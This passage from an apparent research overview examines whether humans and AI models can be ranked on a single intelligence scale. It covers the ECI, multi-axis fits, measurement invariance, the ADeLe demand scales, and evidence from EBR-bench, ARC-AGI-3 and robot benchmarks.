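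AI also shows that a group can have no spread in ability and still be capable. Ten thousand identical copies of a model have no spread, whether the model is GPT-2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

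## Whether humans and machines fit on the same scale

The ECI ranks AI models against one another, but Bostrom's line also includes a village idiot and Ed Witten. Putting people on the ECI creates a problem that no choice of unit or zero point can solve.

In the ECI equation, each benchmark has the same difficulty for every test-taker and a positive slope, so a more capable test-taker has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The same holds for any method that gives each test-taker a single number and has expected scores on every test rise with that number. If a group of people clearly beats an AI model on one test and clearly loses to it on another, no pair of numbers can fit both results.

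Whether people or AI models score higher often depends on the test. Graduates in science and technical subjects solved 98% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, and three volunteers answered nearly every question on VPCT, a set of picture problems about simple physics. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people trained in other fields scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models have scored high on those questions and low on the puzzles.

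Suppose a model scores 40% on ARC-AGI and 80% on GPQA Diamond. On the logistic curve, people lead on ARC-AGI by 4.3 units divided by that test's slope, and the model leads on GPQA by 2.7 units divided by that test's slope. Changing the slopes changes the size of each lead but not its direction. A fit that gives people and the model one ability number each could match both ARC-AGI scores exactly, but only with a GPQA slope near zero, which in effect treats GPQA as a test that doesn't measure ability. It would then predict 51% on GPQA for both, 29 points too high for people and 29 points too low for the model.

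### Adding people to the index

A September 2026 study added nine groups of people, from average people to committees of experts, to the ECI framework. For the single-number version, the researchers left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI and VPCT. This placed people and models on one scale, but only by removing the tests on which their order is most clearly reversed.

The researchers then tried four abilities per test-taker instead of one. Their equation has roughly this form:

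Expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − D)

Here c is the score from guessing, the A's are the test-taker's four abilities, the w's are the weights the benchmark gives them, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. All the weights are positive, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

Two abilities are enough to fit a reversal. Suppose a person's ability is 4 for puzzles and −1 for science, while a model's is 0 for puzzles and 1.5 for science. If we ignore guessing and set D to 0, the person leads by 98% to 50% on a puzzles-only test, and the model leads by 82% to 27% on a science-only test. If a test weights each ability at 0.5, the person leads by 82% to 68%. If it weights puzzles at 0.2 and science at 0.8, the model leads by 77% to 50%.

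The researchers named each of their four axes after the benchmarks that depend on it most. "Skilled generalists" are educated people working outside their own field.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts | Pass experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
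| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP | Above every group of people | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but the newest models haven't taken these tests | None |

The researchers compared how well the one-axis and four-axis versions predicted scores left out of the fit, this time keeping the benchmarks that people find easy. For each version, they summed the log probabilities it gave to those scores. The total was about 1,000 higher with four axes than with one, with a standard error of 33. Three axes would have captured roughly 800 of that gain. Only about 50 scores come from the groups of people, so much of the gain probably comes from differences among AI models. A single number therefore seems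 to lose information even when comparing only AI models.

The models' lead in science is less impressive than it looks. On WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons, the best model scored 81% in chemistry and people with chemistry doctorates scored 43%. But the fit puts even models from 2023 above the experts. The researchers think the science axis mainly rewards recall across a whole field, which is different from doing research. Such recall favors a language model, which has read about nearly all of chemistry, over a chemist who knows a small part of it very well.

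### How firm the four axes are

This analysis has scores for only 6% of the pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and about six scores for the average test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit data this sparse equally well, so repeated runs of the program at first produced two different sets of axes.

The researchers added two assumptions to get one answer. They required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, skilled generalists to be at least as good as average people, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. They also assumed that each new model in a family improves on the last unless the data showed otherwise. With only the assumption about people, the runs still gave different answers.

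The study assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis. It therefore takes for granted a partial ranking of humans, much like the one in dispute for minds in general. This also affects the forecasts. None of the experts took ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the tests that define fluid intelligence, so their position on that axis and the date when models are forecast to pass them both depend heavily on the assumption.

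Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed people differently from the other six. On average, these four placed the human groups 2.7 units lower for agentic capabilities, so the best models would soon pass all of them. On fluid intelligence, they still placed the best models below the average person. They fitted the scores as well as the other six did. The data therefore don't settle whether the best models of August 2026 were better or worse than an average person at abstract puzzles, and the 95% ranges for the crossing dates span years.

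Some of the uncertainty comes from the human scores. The study took 77% as the average person's score on ARC-AGI, based on paid crowd workers, whereas the comparison of Gemini models by Morris and colleagues used 64.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's 75% falls between the two. For two benchmarks in law and finance, the study's "human score" is how often experts agreed with one another rather than a test result. The 81% for experts on GPQA Diamond comes from people answering questions in their own fields, so no single person is likely to score that high on the whole test.

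### Whether a test measures the same thing in both

Even if people and machines never reversed their order, the same score could mean different things for each. Psychologists meet this problem when they compare groups that speak different languages or grew up in different cultures. They ask for measurement invariance: test-takers with the same ability must have the same chances of each score, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this requirement to AI. They describe the score on a test question as:

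Score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

Measurement invariance requires the intercept, the loading (the number of points that one more unit of ability adds) and the pattern of noise to be the same in both groups.

Suppose we use a vocabulary test to estimate reasoning, and people score 10 points for each unit of reasoning. A person with a reasoning level of 5 scores 50. Language models have read far more text than any person, so suppose they score 40 points higher than people at the same reasoning level. A model at level 5 then scores 90, and someone using the human formula would conclude that its level was 9.

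In this example the loadings are equal, so the formula still gives the correct differences between models. A model with a reasoning level of 6 scores 100 and seems to have a level of 10, which is correctly one unit above the other model. We could compare models with each other and people with each other, but not people with models. If the loadings also differed, a unit would mean something different in each group.

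Sühr and colleagues use personality tests to illustrate the danger of comparing human and machine scores. Some questions on these tests are worded in opposite directions, so a language model that gives the same answer every time scores near the middle of the scale, where most human averages also fall. The model seems to have an ordinary human personality only because its answers never varied. A failure of invariance can mean either that the test is flawed or that the trait differs between the two groups, and the scores alone may not show which.

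Results from tests of ability also cast doubt on a shared scale. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave 18 language models 1,053 multiple-choice questions from American school tests and Cambridge English exams. If each question is as difficult for models as for people, models should be more confident of the right answer on questions that more people get right. On the set of questions where model confidence and human success matched most closely, the correlation between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, depending on the model. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, a few models were more confident of the right answer when the question was harder for people. Larger models were not clearly better than small ones at matching people.

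These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and a low correlation can also arise when nearly every question is easy for a model. But the result weakens any scale that applies question difficulties estimated from people to machines. It matters less for rankings of AI models alone, which can use difficulties estimated from other models.

Invariance can fail even for one AI model tested in two ways. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards. One gave the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and the other recorded only whether its answer was right. Measured ability shifted systematically between the two. Their literature review mentions a 2024 study that analyzed 155 people and about 70 AI systems together, using several skills instead of a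 single ability.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones for it. That would avoid false comparisons, but tests made only for AI can't place a machine above or below a person. A shared scale needs tests that both people and machines can take and that pass a check for invariance.

### Taking the human profile as the standard

Defenders of a single scale can object that machines look uneven only because researchers judge them by human standards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) partly supports this objection by linking the finding of jaggedness to definitions that use a well-educated adult as the standard for general intelligence. The same systems might look even under a different standard.

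The objection is right that who counts as "jagged" depends on the standard, but changing the standard doesn't remove the reversals. Measured against the human average, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher in mathematics and lower on visual puzzles, with a jaggedness index of 1.50. If we take Gemini as the standard and keep the human standard deviation as the unit, people score 1.99 below Gemini in mathematics and 1.02 above it on the puzzles, which makes their index 1.50 as well. Each side still leads on one test, so a single number can't fit both results.

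The best-known measure of AI against a human standard averages scores for ten abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard hierarchical model of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

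| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

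GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every row, so it ranks higher under any weights, but its distance from 100% depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 48% if the three kinds of memory together had half of the weight, and 68% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together had half. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, which is a reasonable aim, but the theory of human intelligence doesn't imply that a point of memory equals a point of mathematics.

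The scale also stops at the human level. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis can't score higher there. This cap suits a definition of human-level AI, but it means that the total measures how much of the human profile a system matches. Two systems that both score 100% could still differ greatly in ability.

### Rating what tasks demand

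Another approach keeps several scales and tries to make each one absolute. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The method starts with the tasks instead of the test-takers, using written rubrics to rate how much each question demands on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five cover kinds of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to work through.

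A classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five of the researchers.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure one ability, they used only the questions for which no other ability was needed at a higher level. They plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand, fitted a logistic curve and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, this level was 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

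The result doesn't depend much on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If a tester included every level-5 question 500 times, that figure would fall below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3.

A model's ADeLe profile also does not depend on other AI models, because it uses only that model's answers and the ratings of the questions. The ADeLe Team objects that the ECI's scale can shift as new models and benchmarks are added to the fit. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to factor analysis in the supplement to the *Nature* paper.

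The profiles differ in relative strengths as well as overall level. Larger models mainly had more knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, as expected. They also did better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested that.

### Whether ADeLe's scales are absolute

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which builds on ADeLe, calls its demand scales absolute. Zhou and colleagues want them to be ratio scales, on which a question at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. They also want levels to be roughly comparable across scales, so that a 4 in logic means about the same as a 4 in social science.

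The levels are based on how rare a correct answer would be among people. Roughly, a question is at level 2 if, in 95% of cases, a random group of 100 people would include at least one who could answer it. The necessary group grows tenfold with each level, to 1,000 people at level 3 and 100,000 at level 5.

This gives the steps a common meaning, but the ratios depend on the choice of 95%. If we required only an even chance that someone in the group could answer, a smaller group would be enough, and every level would fall by about 0.64. Levels 3 and 6 would become 2.36 and 5.36, still 3 apart, but the higher would be 2.3 times the lower instead of twice. Zhou and colleagues can reply that zero means no demand at all, whatever the group, but then the step from no demand to level 1 may not be as large as the later steps.

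The rule also makes the scales depend on people. Perhaps nobody a century ago could have answered a genetics question that one adult in a thousand can answer today, and better schools could lower its level further. Zhou and colleagues developed the rule from education statistics and used it as a rough guide. They didn't set the levels by testing the questions on large samples of people, so a model's score of 4.3 isn't a measured comparison with humans.

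For the strongest models, the numbers also depend on extrapolation. The questions stop at level 5 or slightly above, and some models still succeeded more than half the time there. To complete the curve, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail, and gave it half the total weight. They plan to add harder questions and a second rubric for levels 5 to 10. Testing the models of late 2026 would require both, since the strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1.

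### How well the levels predict success

If demand levels capture what makes questions hard for machines, they should predict which questions a model will fail. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict success from a question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this program with one that used numerical summaries of the words in each question and with a language model trained to predict success from the question's full text.

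The table shows the chance that a program predicts a higher probability of success for a randomly chosen question the model got right than for a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word summaries | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
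| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand levels predicted results no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they predicted better on new benchmarks. This is evidence that the ratings reflect some of what makes tasks difficult for machines, which the human success rates in the school tests mostly failed to do. Predictions were still much weaker on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, especially for reasoning models. For o1, the predictive score fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

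Six of the 18 scales predicted almost as well as all of them, so the success of the predictions doesn't show that intelligence has exactly 18 parts. The ADeLe Team also found that the initial list of abilities matters little, provided researchers build prediction programs from it and keep the most useful scales. Several different lists could therefore work about equally well, much as factor analysts can rotate their factors without changing the fit.

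One of the scales measures the length of a task. It is close to METR's time horizon because it rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. The ADeLe Team says that this scale predicts success very well, but that adding other scales improves the predictions substantially.

### What these measures keep

Each of these measures gives up at least one of the four claims that make up an absolute scale.

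| Measure | One ranking | Equal units | True zero | Independent of the group and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-axis version of the ECI | Only within each axis | Only if the assumed curve is right | No | No, new test-takers or tests can move the axes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Yes, up to the human level | By decision, through equal weights | Only as a score of no points | Independent of other AI systems, but not of the human standard or the weights |
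| ADeLe | Only within each scale | Claimed, as equal steps in rarity among people | Claimed, as no demand | Independent of other AI systems and largely of the mix of questions, but not of the people behind the levels |

Hendrycks and colleagues keep the single ranking by choosing the weights themselves. ADeLe gives up the single ranking to come closer to the other three claims. Its profiles can still rank two systems for a particular job, because the job's demands determine which abilities matter. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the task requires 4. A system with abilities of 1, 5, 2 and 1 would probably succeed. On a task with demands of 0, 1, 4 and 0, the first system would have about an even chance and the second would probably fail.

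## What would count as evidence for or against a single scale

Existing scores describe the AI systems we already have. Whether future systems will also fit on one line depends on what makes the scores rise together. There are three main hypotheses:

- One ability: a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, as in Epoch AI's deep world.
- Many abilities: the abilities are separate, but developers raise them together, as in the contingent world.
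- Specialization: the abilities are separate and will drift apart as companies build systems for different purposes.

The experiments on transfer between subjects don't exactly fit either of the first two hypotheses, so we should treat all three as extremes and ask which one the evidence moves us towards.

### How far a result should move us

A result favors one hypothesis over another if it is more likely under the first than under the second, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. Suppose the chance of finding high correlations between tests is 0.9 if one ability drives performance and 0.8 if training raises many abilities together. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees high correlations ends with odds of 1.125 to 1, so the probability that one ability drives performance rises only from 50% to about 53%.

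Low correlations would have been more informative. Their likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.2, so they would have cut the probability of one ability from 50% to 33%.

High correlations count against specialization. If they have a 40% chance of occurring under that hypothesis, someone who starts with equal probabilities for the three hypotheses would, after seeing them, assign 43% to one ability, 38% to many abilities and 19% to specialization.

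These probabilities are invented, but the figures for one ability and many abilities should be close, because both hypotheses were designed to explain high correlations. A second study of the same models adds little evidence, since it mostly repeats the same observation. To separate the two hypotheses, we need results that they predict differently.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Test | One ability | Many abilities | Specialization |
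|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual tasks that nobody had built when the models were trained | Models keep their usual order | The usual order is a poor guide until developers train for the task | The order depends on each system's specialty |
| Adding or removing one subject's training data | Scores in all subjects move together | Mainly that subject's score moves | That subject's score moves, and others may move the opposite way |
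| Models released at the same time | The same order in every subject | Reversals that follow spending and can disappear | Reversals that last and grow |
| Language models, robot controllers and game engines | The best general systems also overtake the specialists | General systems catch up only where developers train them | Specialists keep or extend their lead |
| Machines compared with people | The last human leads disappear close together | Human leads disappear one at a time, as developers work on them | People keep some leads over every single system |

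All five tests bear on whether there is one ranking. Unusual tasks also test whether the ranking depends on the choice of tests, and comparing different kinds of system tests whether it depends on the group being ranked.

None of these results is evidence for or against equal units or a true zero. A gain, however large it looks, shows only that the later model ranks higher, because any other numbers in the same order would fit the results equally well. Gains also occur at the upper end of the scale, so they can't show what a system with no intelligence would be like.

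Evidence for equal units must come from a regularity in the distances, such as the constant ratio of odds that a Rasch model predicts. A true zero requires defining what it means to have none of the ability.

The test that removes training data requires the most control over how models are made. Moonshot AI's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro was inconclusive because hacking overlaps so much with programming. A better experiment would remove a subject that has little in common with the others from every stage of training, and compare several copies trained with and without it. Researchers would also have to supply any facts the subject requires when they test the models, because even a system with a single powerful ability can't know the rules of a game it has never encountered.

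### Learning an unfamiliar board game

Epoch AI suggested finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. Its own EBR-bench comes close. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. The game requires long-term strategy but very little spatial reasoning, so poor vision can't explain a low score. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the benchmark.

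Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results, from July. Models received the rulebook, a database of cards and a map, and could keep notes. They played 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve with practice and stayed far below an expert who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

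The models' main weakness was managing fatigue, which removes cards from a player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about five. The models also tried few kinds of deck, though the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many as Opus 4.8. An experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

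Epoch AI took this as evidence that models remained fairly limited by what their training covered, which favors the view that they have many separate abilities. But low scores across all models don't count against a single ability, because the game may just be hard. How the models rank against each other matters more. Epoch AI thought GPT-5.2 might be about as good at the game as the newer GPT-5.5. We wouldn't expect that if there were a single ability, but the estimates were noisy.

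Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how the results soon changed. A model now plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. To measure learning, the researchers subtract the score the model gets with only two playthroughs and no practice. In July this difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models completed two to three more.

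Epoch AI also paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and two dropped out. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the highest human score, which is all 21 objectives. Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the staff page of one of the benchmark's creators. It did so by exploiting a single powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned.

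This rapid improvement is consistent with a single general ability, since developers had little reason to train models on such an obscure game. But developers had good reason to train models to keep useful notes during long tasks, because customers want that, and the same skill helps in the game. So several separate abilities could explain the improvement almost as well. It would be more informative to know whether models improved at the game in step with their ECI scores, or whether some companies' models improved much more than those scores would suggest.

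### Other unfamiliar tasks

Models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels, taking on average about half as many actions as people.

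ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern. Once a leading model has worked out a puzzle's rules, it usually solves the puzzle about as efficiently as a person. A small improvement in working out the rules could therefore raise the score a lot.

Models also got much better at Slay the Spire, a strategy game they could barely win a few months earlier. Chen (2026) reports in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

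Models would be likely to improve at all three games in the same year if performance at all of them depended on a single ability, but also if several companies decided to train on games in general. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could build tasks that are unrelated to games and that nobody has a commercial reason to train for, then check whether the models that improved most at the games also improved most at these tasks.

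### Predicting one test from the others

If a few abilities lie behind the scores, we should be able to estimate those abilities from some tests and use them to predict scores on the others. Kearns tried this in a 2025 Oxford thesis on construct validity, the question of whether a test measures what researchers say it measures. The data cover 4,395 openly available models and 19 groups of reasoning and language tasks.

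Kearns compared three methods of predicting benchmark scores. The simplest uses only a model's size. Observational scaling laws instead use abilities estimated from the principal components of the scores. A combined method lets size influence the abilities and, like factor analysis, allows for measurement error in each test.

Kearns left out each group of tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 groups. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to fit the relationship between those abilities and the left-out scores, and tested how well each method predicted the scores of the top 20%. The errors below are mean squared differences between predicted and actual scores, on a logarithmic scale.

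| Method | Error on the lower 80% | Error on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Both methods that used scores from other tasks beat size alone on all 19 groups. This fits the correlations that remained after Kearns allowed for size. The advantage of the combined method over observational scaling laws is much less certain. The combined method did better on 12 of the 19 groups, but a gap this large could easily be chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap came from one group of questions about the order of events. A more sensitive test, which compares the methods group by group, still gives a p-value of about 0.18.

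Both methods used five abilities. To test the one-ability hypothesis, Kearns would have had to check whether one number predicted the missing scores as well as five did.

Kearns compared how well ordinary factor analysis and the combined method described the existing scores, but did not compare their predictions. Including model size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity but made the fit itself slightly worse. Kearns concludes that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In the original scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, while the combined method found three large factors that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

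But converting the scores to the logarithmic scale was enough to split the general factor. Ordinary factor analysis of the converted scores, without any information about model size, gave factors of 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore doesn't show that the general factor was only model size.

### Models released at the same time

New models beat old ones on nearly everything, so comparing models released close together is a better way to tell the hypotheses apart. Even a short gap between releases matters. According to the July 8, 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, no model since GPT-4 had led the ECI for much more than three months.

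Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software version, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra scored 164. This continues a pattern of Claude models doing relatively well at software, and the pattern favors many abilities or specialization over a single scale.

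Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores that include another reversal. The column of Anthropic scores combines Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| Benchmark | Anthropic | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
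| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

Anthropic's model beats Astra on all three, which may partly reflect its later release. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is last in programming but first in business workflows. If Google's next few models show the same pattern, specialization will look more likely. If the lead disappears after one release, the reversal may only reflect differences in timing or spending.

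Lasting reversals in how models rank on different tests would limit how well any single number could represent a group of models. If two tests correlate at r, no single number can correlate with both above √((1 + r) / 2). Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between mathematics and multi-step reasoning in 188 models, which makes the limit 0.42. When tests correlate at 0.75, as in many studies of AI, the limit is 0.94.

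### Language models and robots

A chess engine beats any language model at chess but can't write a letter. If the one-ability hypothesis covered every machine, such programs would already have refuted it. Its defenders can reasonably limit it to systems that learn many kinds of task, but they have to set that limit before they see the results.

Robot control is a useful test because companies build both specialized and general models for it. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra excelled at tasks that required some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but did poorly on those that required precise movements. The best specialized models had the opposite strengths. Adding a couple more tasks that Astra was weak at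 could have put another model first.

Two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, compared with 29.8% for Astra, and beat most systems built to control robots. Hindustan Times reports that it could also do tasks it had never explicitly trained on. This is fairly good evidence for one ability, or at least for broadly useful skills, since the specialized systems should have kept their lead if robot control required separate skills. But the evidence depends on Anthropic's account of its own training data.

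*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes another test, in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, GPT-6 Astra 46.1 and Fable 5.1 29.1, the same order as on RoboDojo. If the two tests were unrelated, the three models would finish in the same order one time in six, so the agreement is only weak evidence of a shared ability. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0, well ahead of Fable 5.2, although both are at the top of the ECI.

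### Whether machines come to dominate people

So far no machine dominates people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

If a machine came to dominate people, it would rank above them, but that would be little evidence of why. Improving a single ability would eventually produce this result, and so would improving many separate abilities if developers had enough money to work on all of them. We also still might not be able to rank the machines against each other, since two systems can both dominate people while each is better than the other at something.

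The timing would be more informative. Researchers could list the tasks that people still do better than machines and record when machines overtake them on each one. If one ability drives performance, machines should overtake people on tasks of similar difficulty at about the same time, including tasks nobody has trained them for. If separate training drives it, the timing should depend on when companies started working on each task. If people kept a lead for many years despite heavy spending, that would be evidence for specialization or for some limit that affects all current systems.

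### What spoils the evidence

Benchmark designers often look for tasks that the best models fail, because a test that everyone passes attracts little attention. Epoch AI suspects that this selection effect distorts the correlations. Suppose model A solves 80 out of 100 tasks and model B solves 60, including 10 of the 20 that A fails. A leads by 20 points on the full set. But if a designer keeps only the 20 tasks that A fails, B leads 50% to 0%. The new benchmark makes the abilities look separate because of how the designer chose the tasks.

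EBR-bench has some of this problem, since its creators wanted a game at which AI started out weak. Epoch AI also banned the card after seeing a result, because the card let players skip the planning that Epoch AI wanted to measure. It checked that the ban hardly affected several other models. But the best human player had used the card before the ban, so comparing new models with that player is now slightly unfair to the models.

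Companies can inflate the correlations between benchmark scores by training for well-known benchmarks. If they all work on the same twenty tests, scores on those tests will rise together whether or not the models have improved at anything else. An unusual benchmark avoids this only until it becomes popular, because developers can then start training on similar tasks.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what their models trained on, so it is hard to say which tasks are unusual for them. A board game that few people know may still resemble thousands of artificial games that a company generated for training.

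Tests that are too easy or too hard hide differences between models, so they can't help to rank them. In the humanoid benchmark, all nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software from OpenAI that rivals couldn't use. In EBR-bench, a program summarizes the record of play when it gets too long. Summarizing earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9, so that one setting can change the gap between the two models by about 25 points, or more than five objectives. In a robot experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 attempts in 10 to all 10.

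### Agreeing on the test beforehand

These problems give each side a way to dismiss almost any result. The remedy is to decide in advance what will count.

| Result | How someone could dismiss it | What to agree on first |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep their usual order on a new task | "Their training included something similar" | Which tasks count as new, and what developers must disclose about their data |
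| The usual leader does badly on a new task | "The software held it back" or "the task doesn't need intelligence" | The software, the number of attempts and the list of tasks |
| Two models change places between subjects | "It was chance, or one came out later" | The size of the gap, the range of release dates and how many generations it must last |
| Models stay in the same order for years | "Specialization hasn't started yet" | A date by which reversals should appear |
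| One system beats people at everything | "It only passes each task to a specialist" | Whether a system made of several models counts as one |

Someone with no stake in the outcome should choose the tasks, ideally at random from a long list and without knowing how models score on them. The list should include some tasks that AI already does well, to avoid the selection effect. Keeping the tasks secret until the test would stop companies from training for them.

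Both sides should also state their predictions as probabilities. Suppose they choose five new tasks and two models of the same age, one of which is clearly ahead on the ECI. Supporters of a single ability give that model an 80% chance of winning each task. Their opponents think its overall lead doesn't predict results on unfamiliar tasks, so they give it 50%. If it wins all five, the likelihood ratio is 0.8⁵ / 0.5⁵, or about 10 to 1 in favor of a single ability. Four wins would give less than 3 to 1 in favor, and two wins would give about 6 to 1 against. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Five versions of the same puzzle would provide little more evidence than one.
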